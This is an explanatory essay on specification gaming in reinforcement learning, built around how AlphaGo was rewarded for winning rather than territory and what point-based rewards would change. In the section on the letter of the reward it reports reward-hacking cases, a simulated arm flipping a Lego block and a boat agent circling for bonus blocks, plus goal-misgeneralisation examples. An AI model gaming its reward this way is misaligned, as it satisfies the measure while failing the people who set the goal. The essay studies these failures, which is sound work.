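# Specification gaming in reinforcement learning, with AlphaGo and territory as the example

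## Go, rewards and proxies

Specification gaming, which many researchers call reward hacking, is behaviour that earns an AI system its reward without achieving what its designers wanted. It usually occurs in reinforcement learning, where a program acts, receives a number called the reward, and is repeatedly adjusted to make high-reward behaviour more frequent. The designers decide how to calculate the reward. They also have an intended goal, which they may never have written down. A reward that only stands in for that goal is called a proxy reward, and a system can increase it without achieving the goal.

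The board game Go is useful for studying specification gaming because a finished game yields several numbers, and a designer could use any of them as a program's reward. AlphaGo, the program with which Google-owned DeepMind beat a professional player in October 2015, was rewarded for winning, although people sometimes say it was rewarded for taking territory. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes a reward of zero for every move until the game ended, then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Territory affected the reward only through the final count, which decided the winner. Other Go programs have trained on points. Designers therefore have to choose which number to reward, and consider what happens when that number is not the goal.

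### The rules and the count

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a square grid, called points. Black moves first. The standard board has 19 lines each way and 361 points. Beginners often use a 9×9 board, which has 81 points. Stones stay where they are placed unless they are captured and removed.

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a block, and the empty points next to the block are its liberties. A player captures an enemy block by filling its last liberty, and the whole block comes off the board. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, so capturing it takes four enemy stones, but a stone in a corner takes only two. Most versions of the rules forbid a move that leaves the player's own block without liberties, unless the move also captures enemy stones, which opens a liberty. Another rule, ko, prevents endless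 back-and-forth captures by forbidding a player from immediately retaking a single stone when that would restore the previous position.

The ban on self-capture makes some stones permanently safe. The standard case, which Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud explain in *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go*, is a group that encloses two separate empty points, or "eyes". To capture the group, the opponent would have to fill both eyes, but playing in either one is self-capture. Safe groups like this wall off parts of the board, and the empty points inside are territory. An empty region belongs to Black if every stone on its border is black, and to nobody if it touches both colours.

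A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both pass in succession. Under Chinese rules, each player's area score is the number of their stones on the board plus the number of empty points those stones surround. White then adds komi, a bonus of usually 7.5 points that makes up for Black moving first. The half point rules out a tie. The margin is the difference between the two final totals.

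Japanese and Korean players count differently, adding captured stones to territory and leaving out the stones on the board. Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues (2012) describe this method in *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* and note that the major scoring systems almost always produce the same result. The agreement follows mostly from arithmetic. A player's stones on the board equal the stones that player has placed minus the stones the opponent has captured. Black's lead by area therefore equals Black's lead by territory and captures, plus the difference between the number of stones Black has placed and the number White has placed. If the players alternate until the end, that difference is zero or one.

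Bouzy's lecture slides, *Monte-Carlo Tree Search (MCTS) for Computer Go*, show a 9×9 game from the empty board. Blocks form, White captures a black stone, and the borders close. Experienced players would stop there, since both can see who owns what. In the slides, White invades Black's territory anyway. Black captures the invaders, and a second invasion also fails. Both players pass when neither has anything left to gain. Under area scoring, Black has 44 of the board's 81 points and White has 37. Black is seven points ahead, but White receives 7.5 points of komi and wins by half a point.

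### The same game as a learning problem

For a learning program, that game is a sequence of positions and moves with a number at the end. A position consists of the arrangement of stones, whose turn it is, and enough history to apply the ko rule. A policy is the program's rule for choosing moves. In AlphaGo, it was a neural network that gave every legal move a probability. If the designers reward winning, the reward is zero until the game ends, when Black gets −1 and White gets +1.

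The reward is a number that sets the direction and size of the adjustment to the program. The program can't spend or enjoy it. In a common method, the training algorithm waits for the result, then makes every move the winner chose somewhat more probable and every move the loser chose somewhat less so. This is crude, because if Black plays 30 good moves and one bad one and loses, all 31 become less probable. Over many games, though, good moves turn up more often on the winning side and the errors average out. The algorithm separates good moves from bad only by the reward at the end, so a different reward would favor different moves.

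Designers can supply those games through self-play, in which the program plays against itself or earlier versions of itself. Each game produces a winner and a loser to learn from, without a human opponent.

A value estimate is a prediction, made from a mid-game position, of the reward still to come. With rewards of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a value of 0.2 for Black corresponds to a 60% chance of winning, because 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The correct estimate depends on the reward. Once the borders in the 9×9 game have closed, Black will lose by half a point if there are no more blunders. The correct value for Black in that position is therefore −1 if the program is learning to win and −0.5 if it is learning to maximise the margin.

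Tree search means looking ahead through possible moves and combining the evaluations of the positions they lead to. Silver and colleagues estimate that Go has about 250 legal moves per position and lasts about 150 moves, which makes roughly 250<sup>150</sup> possible continuations. That is too many to search completely, so programs sample them. In the simplest form of the Monte Carlo method that Gelly and colleagues describe, the program plays out *N* simulated games that begin with a candidate move, adds up the reward *W* from those games, and takes *W*/*N* as the value of the move. If a win counts 1 and a loss 0, a move that wins 60 of 100 simulated games has a value of 0.6. Monte Carlo tree search builds on this by steering later simulations towards the moves that have done well so far. The reward therefore shapes the policy during training and can also decide which move looks best during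 play.

### Three numbers a designer could pay for

The obvious candidates are the win, the margin and the territory. A few possible endings on the 9×9 board, with komi at 7.5, show how the win and the margin relate:

| Final area, Black–White | Margin for Black | Win/loss reward for Black |
|---|---|---|
| 43–38 | −2.5 | −1 |
| 44–37 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 45–36 | +1.5 | +1 |
| 60–21 | +31.5 | +1 |

Changing the score from 44–37 to 45–36 moves one point from one player to the other and changes who wins. Moving another fifteen points, to reach 60–21, increases the margin by 30 but doesn't affect the result.

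A player with a positive margin at the end of a game has won, but when outcomes are uncertain, the move with the highest expected margin may not be the one most likely to win. Suppose White receives 7.5 points for moving second, and Black can either play safe and finish at 45–36 for certain, or start a fight that ends at 60–21 half the time and at 43–38 the other half. The safe line has an expected margin of 1.5 points and always wins. The fight has an expected margin of 14.5 points but loses half the time. A program that maximises the expected margin picks the fight. If its designers wanted wins, it gets more reward while giving them less of what they wanted. This calculation isn't yet evidence about any real program, but it shows the mechanism to look for.

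Territory alone would be a stranger reward. When Black adds a stone inside its own territory, the area score does not change, but the territory drops by one because an empty point is now occupied. A program rewarded only for territory would lose reward for a move that did not change its score under Chinese rules. Rewarding territory during the game, before the borders settle, would be worse still because, as Gelly and colleagues point out, the opponent's better strategic position often compensates for a lead in territory.

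Some proxies for winning don't involve points. Couëtoux and colleagues mention a reward of 1 whenever the program reproduces an expert's move. DeepMind began AlphaGo's training similarly, with a network that learned to predict human moves, and then used reinforcement learning to adjust it towards what Silver and colleagues call "the correct goal of winning games". Imitation is a decent proxy because good players' moves tend to win, but a program can improve at predicting human moves without becoming more likely to beat human players.

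### When the letter of the reward is not the goal

DeepMind's *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the definition that best suits these cases. It defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Its main example is a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face, measured when the arm was not touching the block. Turning the block upside down on the table also raised its bottom face and was much easier than stacking, so the arm did that instead.

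They also describe an agent steering a boat in the racing game Coast Runners. The designers wanted it to finish the course quickly, and to help it learn they added a reward for hitting green blocks along the track. The agent instead went in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. Designers commonly add rewards for steps toward a goal, because an agent that earns nothing until the finish may take very long to learn anything. Territory is tempting as a reward in Go for the same reason, since the program can earn it before the game is over.

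Krakovna and colleagues put the blame on the specification and not on the learning algorithm. For a researcher who only wants to know whether an algorithm can maximise a given number, the flipped block is good news, since the algorithm found a cheap solution nobody had thought of. It is bad news for anyone who wanted a stack. They add that a stronger algorithm may find an intricate flaw in a reward that a weaker one would have missed, so a slightly wrong reward can work well for years and then stop working when the training improves. (The general tendency of a measure to fail once people or programs optimise for it goes by the name of Goodhart's law.)

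A surprising solution is not evidence of specification gaming. AlphaGo's Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol startled human experts, and Krakovna and colleagues use it to show that the inventiveness behind gaming can also produce desirable solutions when the specification is correct. They place such solutions on a spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to tell the desirable ones from the rest. I think this matters less in Go than elsewhere, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning.

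### When the reward was right and the system still went wrong

An agent can behave badly even when its reward is correctly specified. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) discusses an agent that received a reward if and only if it collected a coin, which is what its designers wanted it to do. During training, the coin was always in the same place. When researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old location, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) recounts. The agent had learned to reach that location, which during training had earned the same reward as learning to collect coins. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation.

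In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use the term only for failures in which the system can still do the intended task in the new situation but its behaviour fits some other goal. In one of their experiments, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, with a positive reward for each correct sphere and a negative one for each mistake. It trained beside an expert partner that always knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. The researchers then swapped in a partner that always went the wrong way. The agent skilfully followed it past every obstacle, collecting one penalty after another, although the penalties were among its inputs. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. They do not count this failure as goal misgeneralisation because the agent was no longer doing anything competent.

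Designers can often tell which problem they have by looking at the reward. The arm that flipped the Lego block scored well despite not doing what its designers wanted, while the agent that followed the wrong partner scored very badly. The two problems also need different fixes. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent gathered apples while monsters chased it, and could pick up shields for protection. After training on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always around, it kept hoarding shields when the monsters were gone, though it had never received a reward for a shield. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this with no change to the reward. No amount of extra training would have fixed the Lego arm, because its reward was wrong from the start. The two faults can also occur together, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes, when designers specify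 the goal imperfectly and the system then generalises badly from what they specified.

DeepMind trained AlphaGo's value network only for a komi of 7.5, and Silver and colleagues kept that komi even in test games where the opponent received free stones at the start. Suppose they had cut it to 0.5 without retraining, and a program relying on that network had taken White. The program could have played skilfully towards finishing five points behind on the board, which wins with a komi of 7.5 but loses with 0.5. Its reward would still have been correct for the games it trained on.

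## Rewarding only the win: how AlphaGo learned and played

The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 went through four rounds of training. In the first two, it learned only to copy human moves. The other two used wins and losses, as did the search that AlphaGo ran during play. Silver and colleagues describe the rounds in enough detail to show how the final count on the board affected AlphaGo's choice of moves.

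### From copying moves to winning games

The first stage used about 30 million positions from games that strong amateurs had played on the KGS Go Server. The training algorithm adjusted a 13-layer policy network to make the human's move in each position more probable, and it treated the loser's moves the same as the winner's. After about three weeks, the network's first choice matched the human's in 57% of positions it had not seen. The best result from other research groups was 44.4%. DeepMind also trained a smaller, cruder policy on human moves. It matched them only 24.2% of the time, but it chose a move in two millionths of a second, compared with three thousandths for the large network.

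Reinforcement learning began with a copy of the large network. The copy played against opponents drawn at random from its own earlier versions, because a network that only ever meets its current self can become too specialised in beating that one opponent. After each game the software counted the board, gave the winner +1 and the loser −1, and changed the network by this rule:

Δρ ∝ z<sub>t</sub> · ∂ log p<sub>ρ</sub>(a<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>) / ∂ρ

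ρ stands for the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. The position at move *t* is s<sub>t</sub>, the move played there is a<sub>t</sub>, and p<sub>ρ</sub>(a<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>) is the probability the network gave that move. The derivative is the direction in which to shift the weights to make the move more probable. The result of the game for the player who made the move is z<sub>t</sub>, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A win shifts the weights in the direction of the derivative, and a loss shifts them the opposite way. The margin doesn't affect z<sub>t</sub>, so a win by half a point shifts the weights as much as a win by sixty.

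In a second training run, DeepMind replaced z<sub>t</sub> with z<sub>t</sub> − v(s<sub>t</sub>), where v(s<sub>t</sub>) is a value estimate for the position. A win from a position valued at 0.9 then gives a learning signal of only 0.1, while a win from one valued at −0.6 gives 1.6. The algorithm therefore learns little from routine moves in won positions and more from moves in games that turned around. Silver and colleagues report that this made the program slightly stronger.

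The whole stage took one day and 1.28 million games. Afterwards the network won more than 80% of its games against the imitation network. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program. Pachi ran 100,000 simulations for every move, while DeepMind's network ran none and picked its moves directly from its probabilities. An earlier network from another project, trained only on human moves, had won 11% against Pachi. The comparison with the imitation network is more informative because both networks had the same structure and the new one started with the imitation network's weights. The imitation network had trained for three weeks on human moves, and one day of further training on game results made it much stronger.

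### Predicting the winner and searching

The third stage produced the value network, which DeepMind first tried training on complete human games. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone but share one result, so the network memorised the results of particular games. Its average squared error was 0.19 on games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones.

The researchers solved this by generating more than 30 million self-play games and keeping one position from each. The imitation network played the opening moves, up to a randomly chosen point. The software then made one random legal move, and the self-play network finished the game for both sides. The training data included the position right after the random move and the result of the game. On these data the errors were 0.226 for positions used in training and 0.234 for new ones, so the prediction network had largely stopped memorising.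 Training moved each of its predictions towards +1 or −1, depending on who had won.

During play, AlphaGo combined these parts in a tree search. Each simulation starts from the current position and descends the tree, at every step taking the move with the highest sum of two numbers. One is Q, the average evaluation of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. The other is a bonus for moves that the search has not yet explored much:

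u = c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

P is the probability the imitation network assigned to the move, and c is a constant, which DeepMind set to 5 for the Fan Hui match. The bonus directs simulations first to moves a strong human might play. It shrinks as a move is visited more often, so the choice depends increasingly on Q.

AlphaGo scored the position at the end of the branch by averaging the value network's prediction v with the result z of a playout, in which the fast policy played both sides to the end of the game. The result was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the value network predicted 0.4 and the playout ended in a loss, the position scored (0.4 − 1)/2 = −0.3. When the time was up, AlphaGo played the move with the most visits. It resigned when the best available Q fell below −0.8, which corresponds to a 10% chance of winning.

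Silver and colleagues found that the imitation network worked better inside this search than the stronger self-play network. They suggest that human players consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. The finished AlphaGo therefore used a network trained to copy people to pick which moves to consider, and evaluated positions largely with one trained to predict the winner.

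AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs, running on a single machine with five seconds per move. Even when it gave its opponents four free moves at the start, it won 77% of games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi. It beat Fan Hui 5–0 in the formal match and 3–2 in faster informal games.

### What AlphaGo Zero changed and what it kept

Two years later DeepMind trained a version without human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves and learned entirely from self-play. Its only input was the current and recent positions of the stones, with no hand-designed features. One network replaced the earlier policy and value networks, and the search no longer used a fast policy to play games out to the end.

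The reward was still +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. DeepMind trained the network to minimise

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the result z and the network's prediction v. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities p match π, the proportions in which the search visited the moves. The third keeps the weights θ small. Only the first term contains the result of the game, but the search that produces π uses the network's predictions of who will win, so the result also affects the policy indirectly. When the network predicts that a move will lead to a win, the search visits that move more often, and the network learns to give it a higher probability. DeepMind also used wins to choose between networks. A new network generated the training games only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the current best.

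After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat an earlier version of AlphaGo 100–0. That version had defeated Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the previous decade. A larger AlphaGo Zero network, trained for 40 days, won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online in late 2016 and early 2017. Master used nearly the same algorithm as Zero, but its training started with human games.

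Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict human moves. On professional games, it chose the human's move 54.3% of the time, while AlphaGo Zero did so 49.0% of the time after three days of training. But Zero had become the stronger player within its first 24 hours of training. If DeepMind had selected networks by how well they predicted professional moves, it would have chosen the weaker player.

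### Where territory enters

The claim that AlphaGo's reward was territory has a grain of truth, because the software could not know who had won without counting. Write *m* for Black's margin:

m = Black's area − White's area − 7.5

Black's reward is +1 if *m* is above zero and −1 if it is below. The expected reward is 2 × P(m > 0) − 1, where P(m > 0) is the probability that Black wins. The reward depends on the sign of *m* but not on its size.

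| Stage | What it learned or calculated from | What it took from the final count |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation network | Human moves | Nothing |
| Fast playout policy | Human moves | Nothing |
| Self-play network | Results of its own games | Who won |
| Value network | Results of 30 million self-play games | Who won |
| Search during play | Value estimates and playouts | Who won each playout |

An extra point therefore raised the expected reward only if it raised the chance of winning. If one more point early in an even game raises Black's chance from 50% to 52%, the expected reward rises by 0.04. In a finished position where Black trails by half a point, taking one more point from White raises the reward by 2, its full range. When the borders are closed and Black is ahead by 20, another point adds nothing to the reward. A reward proportional to the margin would rise by the same amount in all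 three positions.

AlphaGo still had reason to take territory for most of the game, since a player who is ahead on the board usually has a better chance of winning, but it had to learn this connection. The 2015 networks received 48 layers of information about each position, including stone colour, liberties and how many stones a move would capture, but no estimate of territory. AlphaGo Zero received even less information. After three hours of self-play training, it chased captures greedily, like a human beginner. After 19 hours, Silver and colleagues judged that it understood territory, influence and which groups could survive. A game from hour 70 ended in a half-point win for White after several battles. Someone who watched that game might reasonably conclude that territory had been the aim.

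In the early and middle parts of its games, AlphaGo freely traded territory when the trade helped it win. DeepMind's *Innovations of AlphaGo* describes a game in which AlphaGo, as Black, held little secure territory while White had three corners. Black's stones instead had influence, which means they affected the fighting in the open areas around them. AlphaGo even played an exchange that made White's position more solid, because it improved Black's prospects elsewhere. In a second game, it gave up influence by playing six stones along the second line from the edge, which gained it 4 points of territory. Go players traditionally regard this as a losing way to play, but the stones kept White's groups apart, and AlphaGo gradually wore down White's influence and took a winning advantage. DeepMind chose both games to show off the program's strengths, so we can't judge from them how often such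 trades helped. But they do show that a reward for territory held at each moment would have discouraged some of AlphaGo's best-regarded play.

### Move 37

AlphaGo's most famous unexpected move was move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, in March 2016. AlphaGo left a group of stones in the lower half of the board and played just beneath a single white stone in a different area. *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go* (Snell, 2016) quotes Wired's account of the commentators' confusion and Fan Hui's reaction: "It's not a human move." Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000.

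The search formula shows how a program guided by human habits could find such a move. For a move the search has not visited, the bonus is 5 × P × √(total visits). With P at 1 in 10,000, the bonus is 0.05 after 10,000 simulations and 0.5 after a million. (These figures use the constant from the Fan Hui match, which DeepMind may have changed for the Lee match.) Evaluations run from −1 to +1, so a bonus of 0.5 is enough to make the search try an unlikely move when the alternatives look roughly equal. After that, the search relies more and more on the move's evaluations, which depend on who wins.

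If AlphaGo had been rewarded for predicting human moves, Move 37 would have been close to the worst choice available. But it was rewarded only for winning, so an unusual move carried no penalty. AlphaGo won the game when Lee resigned after 211 moves, which was the result its designers wanted. The flipped Lego block was just as inventive as Move 37, but it earned reward without doing what its designers wanted.

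The move's contribution to the win is harder to judge. DeepMind describes it as pivotal, but a program strong enough to win four games out of five might have won this one with an ordinary move. Experts also had trouble telling AlphaGo's innovations from its errors. In the fifth game it played a move that *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Google, 2016) describes as either a mistake or a creative new idea. The American professional Michael Redmond thought it looked like a mistake. AlphaGo won that game as well, but it could have done so despite a mistake.

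### After Lee Sedol's move 78

Lee won the fourth game. AlphaGo held a strong position until Lee's move 78. Redmond called the move "really brilliant", and Google also rated it a 1 in 10,000 choice. AlphaGo answered with a mistake. After its winning chances dropped, it played a series of moves that made no sense to the experts watching.

Anders Kierulf, who develops the Go program SmartGo, offered an explanation the same day in *Wishful Thinking* (2016). He points to moves 87 and 161, both threats that Lee could easily refute. Playing such a threat either loses points or uses up an option that might have been useful later. He attributes the problem to the way tree search averages its simulations.

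Suppose Black is behind and a quiet move has a value of −0.70. A threat has a value of −0.75 if White answers it and +0.90 if White plays elsewhere. White will answer, so the threat is worse. But if the search spends 10% of its simulations on White playing elsewhere, the threat's average value is 0.9 × (−0.75) + 0.1 × 0.90 = −0.585, which looks better than the quiet move's −0.70. More simulations would reduce the error, because the search gradually concentrates on White's best reply. Kierulf proposes assuming that the opponent will choose that reply and using only its value.

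The win reward made this error more visible. A human player who is slightly behind usually tries to keep the game close and waits for the opponent to slip. AlphaGo's reward was −1 for any loss, so a move that turned a 2-point deficit into a 10-point one carried no penalty in itself. The larger deficit counted against the move only if AlphaGo's evaluations reflected the lower chance of a comeback, and in this position they apparently did not.

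Some programs correct for this by changing the komi in their calculations. When SmartGo is behind, it calculates as if it had enough extra points to have a good chance of winning. This leads it to play sensible moves, and it can take the lead if the opponent errs. AlphaGo did not use this technique, and Kierulf thought it would not have worked well because the value network had learned which side a position favoured, but not by how many points.

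The game is a poor example of specification gaming, although AlphaGo's moves looked absurd. Its designers wanted it to win and rewarded it only for winning, but it resigned and received the reward for a loss. It chose those moves because it misjudged which ones could still win.

### Half-point wins and lost points

In May 2017, AlphaGo won the first of three games against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. However, Garlock's *AlphaGo prevails over Ke Jie 9P in first round of 3-game match* (2017) reports that Kierulf saw no point at which Ke Jie had a real chance, and that Redmond seemed to agree. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said after the game that AlphaGo maximises its probability of winning, not the size of the win, so it takes "the most certain path to victory, with less risk". VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely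 beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017) gives the same explanation in its headline.

In the 60 online games that AlphaGo Master played against professionals around New Year 2017, it usually took an early lead, and Redmond admired the way it simplified complicated positions in the middle of the game. AGA E-Journal's *Redmond's AlphaGo-AlphaGo commentaries launched* (2017) quotes him as saying that it also had "a disturbing habit of losing several points in the endgame", the last phase, in which the players settle the borders between largely fixed territories. Redmond added that Master gave up these points to win by the smallest possible margin.

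The results support a weaker version of that claim. *AlphaGo*, a collection of game records hosted by the Dutch research institute CWI, lists all 60 games. Master's opponents resigned 45 times and ran out of time once. The other 14 games ended with a count, and Master won two by half a point, three by 1.5, three by 2.5, two by 4.5, three by 5.5 and one by 7.5. These margins are small, but players who are far behind tend to resign, so the games that reach a count are mostly the closer ones. The margins also don't show how many points Master gave away. It may have been 12 points ahead before winning by 5.5, or never more than half a point ahead in a game it won by half a point. We depend on Redmond's analysis of the positions for that information.

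The records of AlphaGo's games against itself are less helpful, though people often tell the same story about them. All 50 self-play games that DeepMind published in May 2017 ended in resignation. If this version used a resignation rule like the earlier one's, the losing side would resign when its estimated chance of winning fell too low, whether it was behind by half a point or by thirty. Fourteen games lasted more than 300 moves, so much of their endgame can be studied, but finding a final margin requires playing out the rest of the game. Redmond, introducing his commentaries on this series, said he had wanted to see which of Master's traits had survived, and that AlphaGo had "changed dramatically". His remark about lost points was about Master's games against people.

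Whether the habit was a flaw depends on what people wanted from the program. DeepMind wanted wins, and Master won all 60 games. After the Lee match, Redmond had said AlphaGo could become a huge study tool for professionals. Professionals studying the endgame want to see the largest move every time, but Master's training had never rewarded it for finding that move when a smaller one would also win.

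### Caution or indifference

Hassabis's explanation and Redmond's observation may describe two different behaviours, both of which follow from rewarding only the win. One possibility is caution, meaning that AlphaGo gave up points because the alternative carried a greater risk of losing the game. The other is indifference, meaning that several moves were certain to win and the reward did not favour the one that won by more. The point-losing move has a higher chance of winning than the move a professional would prefer if the reason is caution, but the same chance if it is indifference.

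Go players argued about this within days of the Lee match. In *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*, a 2016 thread on a Go forum, Bill Spight argued that players generally maximise their chance of winning by maximising the difference in territory. When another player objected that greed gets punished, Spight replied that a player whose greed is punished has not maximised the difference.

Spight is right about perfect play, because if a player can force a win, the move that forces the largest margin also wins. But many other moves may win by less, and a program rewarded only for winning is indifferent among them. When a program has to estimate the outcome, his claim no longer holds, because the move with the highest expected margin can carry a larger risk of defeat, as with the fight on the 9×9 board. Caution can affect the program's choice of move only while that kind of uncertainty remains.

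Spight also raised a problem with the caution reading. A player with a smaller lead is more likely to lose the game through a later mistake. Giving away points for no return is therefore an odd way to be careful unless the program's evaluations are completely reliable, and AlphaGo's were not. AGA E-Journal's *AlphaGo Zero-AlphaGo Master* (2017) quotes Redmond on a game in which Master seemed to be "closing up shop", as it had when it was winning against humans. He wondered whether Master had misread a 60-move sequence that decided whether a group lived, and so was wrapping up a game it had not yet won.

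The clearest case for indifference to points comes from another game in May 2017, between AlphaGo and a team of five professionals. According to the CWI collection, the team was far behind when it tried a tricky move that might gain one or two points, and AlphaGo conceded much more. Caution could explain giving up one or two points to avoid complications, but it explains the larger concession less well. Still, the largest concession may also have been the simplest option, and one anecdote can't rule that out.

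A third explanation is that AlphaGo was bad at small endgame calculations, which are hard even for dedicated players. In *AlphaGo vs. AlphaGo*, a forum thread about the 50 self-play games, one player admits to not knowing which of two tiny moves is worth more, and Spight doubts that AlphaGo could solve one such problem in 45 seconds. But a player who makes such errors should sometimes lose a close game, and Master won eight games by 2.5 points or less and lost none. That suggests its play was accurate when a point would have changed the winner, although eight games are few and its opponents may never have come close to winning.

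The search formula also gives some support to indifference. When several moves have the same Q, the bonus alone decides between them, and the search visits them roughly in proportion to P. AlphaGo then plays the one to which its network assigned the highest probability. In the 2015 version, P came from human games. Human players generally try not to waste points, so P may have kept the endgame looking tidy. Master's network had trained further on the choices of its own search, which gave no credit for a larger win. This is an inference from the published method, and DeepMind did not test it, but it would explain why Redmond saw the habit so clearly in Master.

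The program's evaluation at the moment it gave up a point would help separate the explanations. For one position from an informal game against Fan Hui, Silver and colleagues published the value estimate and the share of simulations for each leading move. The same data for Master's loose endgame moves would show whether it rated the point-losing move at, say, 99% and the larger one at 97%, which would indicate caution, or rated both at 99.9%. Positions so close to the end that a computer can search them completely would be better still, because the search could show that every sensible move wins for certain, leaving no risk to avoid.

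An experiment could also settle it. A contributor to the *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame* thread suggested letting the program choose the move with the larger margin whenever its estimated chance of winning was almost as good, say, within 0.01%. If caution explains the lost points, the modified program should win slightly less often, because it would be giving up real safety. If the program is instead indifferent to its margin, its record should stay the same while its margins grow. It might also win more often, because the extra points would protect it when it had misjudged a position.

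Both readings are probably right, at different stages of the game. Master's habit of simplifying the middle game looks like caution, because the result was still open and a complicated fight could have changed it. The points it lost after the borders had closed look more like indifference to the margin. Neither was a failure of the reward, which was designed to produce wins, and it did. A designer who also cared about the margin would have had to reward it too, as the developers of some later Go programs did.

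## Rewarding points: what happens when a Go program is paid for territory

Suppose a Go program has narrowed its choice to two moves. Move A wins by half a point with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses by half a point. Move B wins by 30.5 points with probability 0.4 and otherwise loses by 4.5. (Margins that differ by an odd number of points are rare under Chinese rules, so imagine Japanese counting.) The expected margins are:

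A: 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4

B: 0.4 × 30.5 − 0.6 × 4.5 = 9.5

A program that maximises its expected margin picks B and loses six games in ten. With AlphaGo's reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the expected reward is 0.8 for A and −0.2 for B, so the program picks A. A program rewarded for margin would pick B even if B won only 15% of the time, because one win by 30.5 points outweighs six losses by 4.5.

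Under perfect play, the move with the largest margin also wins if any move does, but a real program can't foresee the result and has to average over the possible ones. The average margin depends on how large the wins and losses are, while the chance of winning depends only on how often the margin is above zero. A program that maximizes the average margin can therefore prefer a move with a small chance of a large win to one that would probably win by a few points.

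Averaging also hurts a program that is behind. Suppose it can either lose by 4.5 points for certain or gamble on a move that wins by half a point one time in five and otherwise loses by 20.5. The gamble has an expected margin of −16.3, so a program rewarded for margin would choose the certain loss, even though only the gamble can win.

Some early programs ranked moves by their average score divided by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the results spread. In *MonteGNU. Stat questions*, on the GNU Go developers' mailing list, Farnebäck (2006) explains that this ranks moves by their chance of winning if the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), but that they don't. The ratios for moves A and B are 1.33 and 0.55, which correctly puts A first. But if the scores were normally distributed, a ratio of 0.55 would correspond to a 71% chance of winning, and B wins only 40%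 of the time.

### Two networks that learned from points

Researchers were training Go networks on points long before AlphaGo. *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go*, by Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski, describes a network that learned to predict Black's margin on a 9×9 board by playing against itself. It looked one move ahead and tended to choose moves that led to a good predicted margin. Temporal difference learning adjusts the prediction for each position towards the prediction for the next one, and the last prediction towards the actual result. The network needed 659,000 games before it could narrowly beat Wally, a weak public-domain program.

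Their second design predicted who would end up with each point on the board. Go stones mostly stay where players put them, so the final position shows in detail where each side gained and lost. The network also applied the same small sets of weights all over the board, so a pattern it learned in one place helped it elsewhere. One version, with fewer than 500 weights, trained against Wally and then against a commercial program, The Many Faces of Go. Within 3,000 games, it could beat Many Faces set to a low playing level.

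A second version that trained by self-play is the closer comparison with the 659,000-game network. It narrowly beat Wally after 3,000 games, less than 1/200 as many. Schraudolph and colleagues changed both the network's structure and its prediction target, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. The second network still evaluated a position by its points, but it learned from each point separately. Neither network learned from wins, so the experiment also can't show whether points are a worse reward than wins.

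The small network's weights show the effect of counting territory. A stone lowered the network's estimate for the point it stood on and raised the estimates for the surrounding points. Schraudolph and colleagues explain that a stone takes up a point of territory while securing the area nearby.

### Average score or percentage of wins

Monte Carlo programs evaluate a move by playing simulated games from it, and they can record either the score or the winner of each simulation. Gobble, the first such Go program, averaged the scores in 1993. Crazy Stone still did so in 2006, when Coulom's *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* reported its results in 100-game matches on a 9×9 board. Crazy Stone won 61% of its games against Indigo, another Monte Carlo program. Against GNU Go, it won 25% with four minutes per game, 32% with eight and 36% with sixteen.

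A year later Crazy Stone was counting wins, choosing the move with the best winning rate. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone* (Coulom, 2007), a set of slides, titles one example game "Win by 0.5, Lose by a lot". By then the program had beaten KCC Igo 15–4 on the full board and held a rank of 2 kyu, a fairly strong amateur level, on the KGS server. But the improvement came largely from patterns learned from human games. Coulom puts the program at about 30 kyu on the full board, a beginner's level, before it used them. The slides don't compare two versions that differ only in whether they count points or wins.

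Other programmers had the same preference. *Eighteenth KGS Computer Go Tournament* reports that Monte Carlo programs had proved more effective when they maximised their chance of winning rather than the margin. It explains that this is why such programs gave away points once they were sure of winning, which sometimes let an opponent catch up until the game was very close.

By contrast, Chaslot, Saito and colleagues reported in *Monte Carlo Strategies for Computer Go* (2006) that their program, Mango, was stronger when it averaged final scores than when it counted wins. They mention this in a footnote, without figures, and add that many factors seemed to affect the choice.

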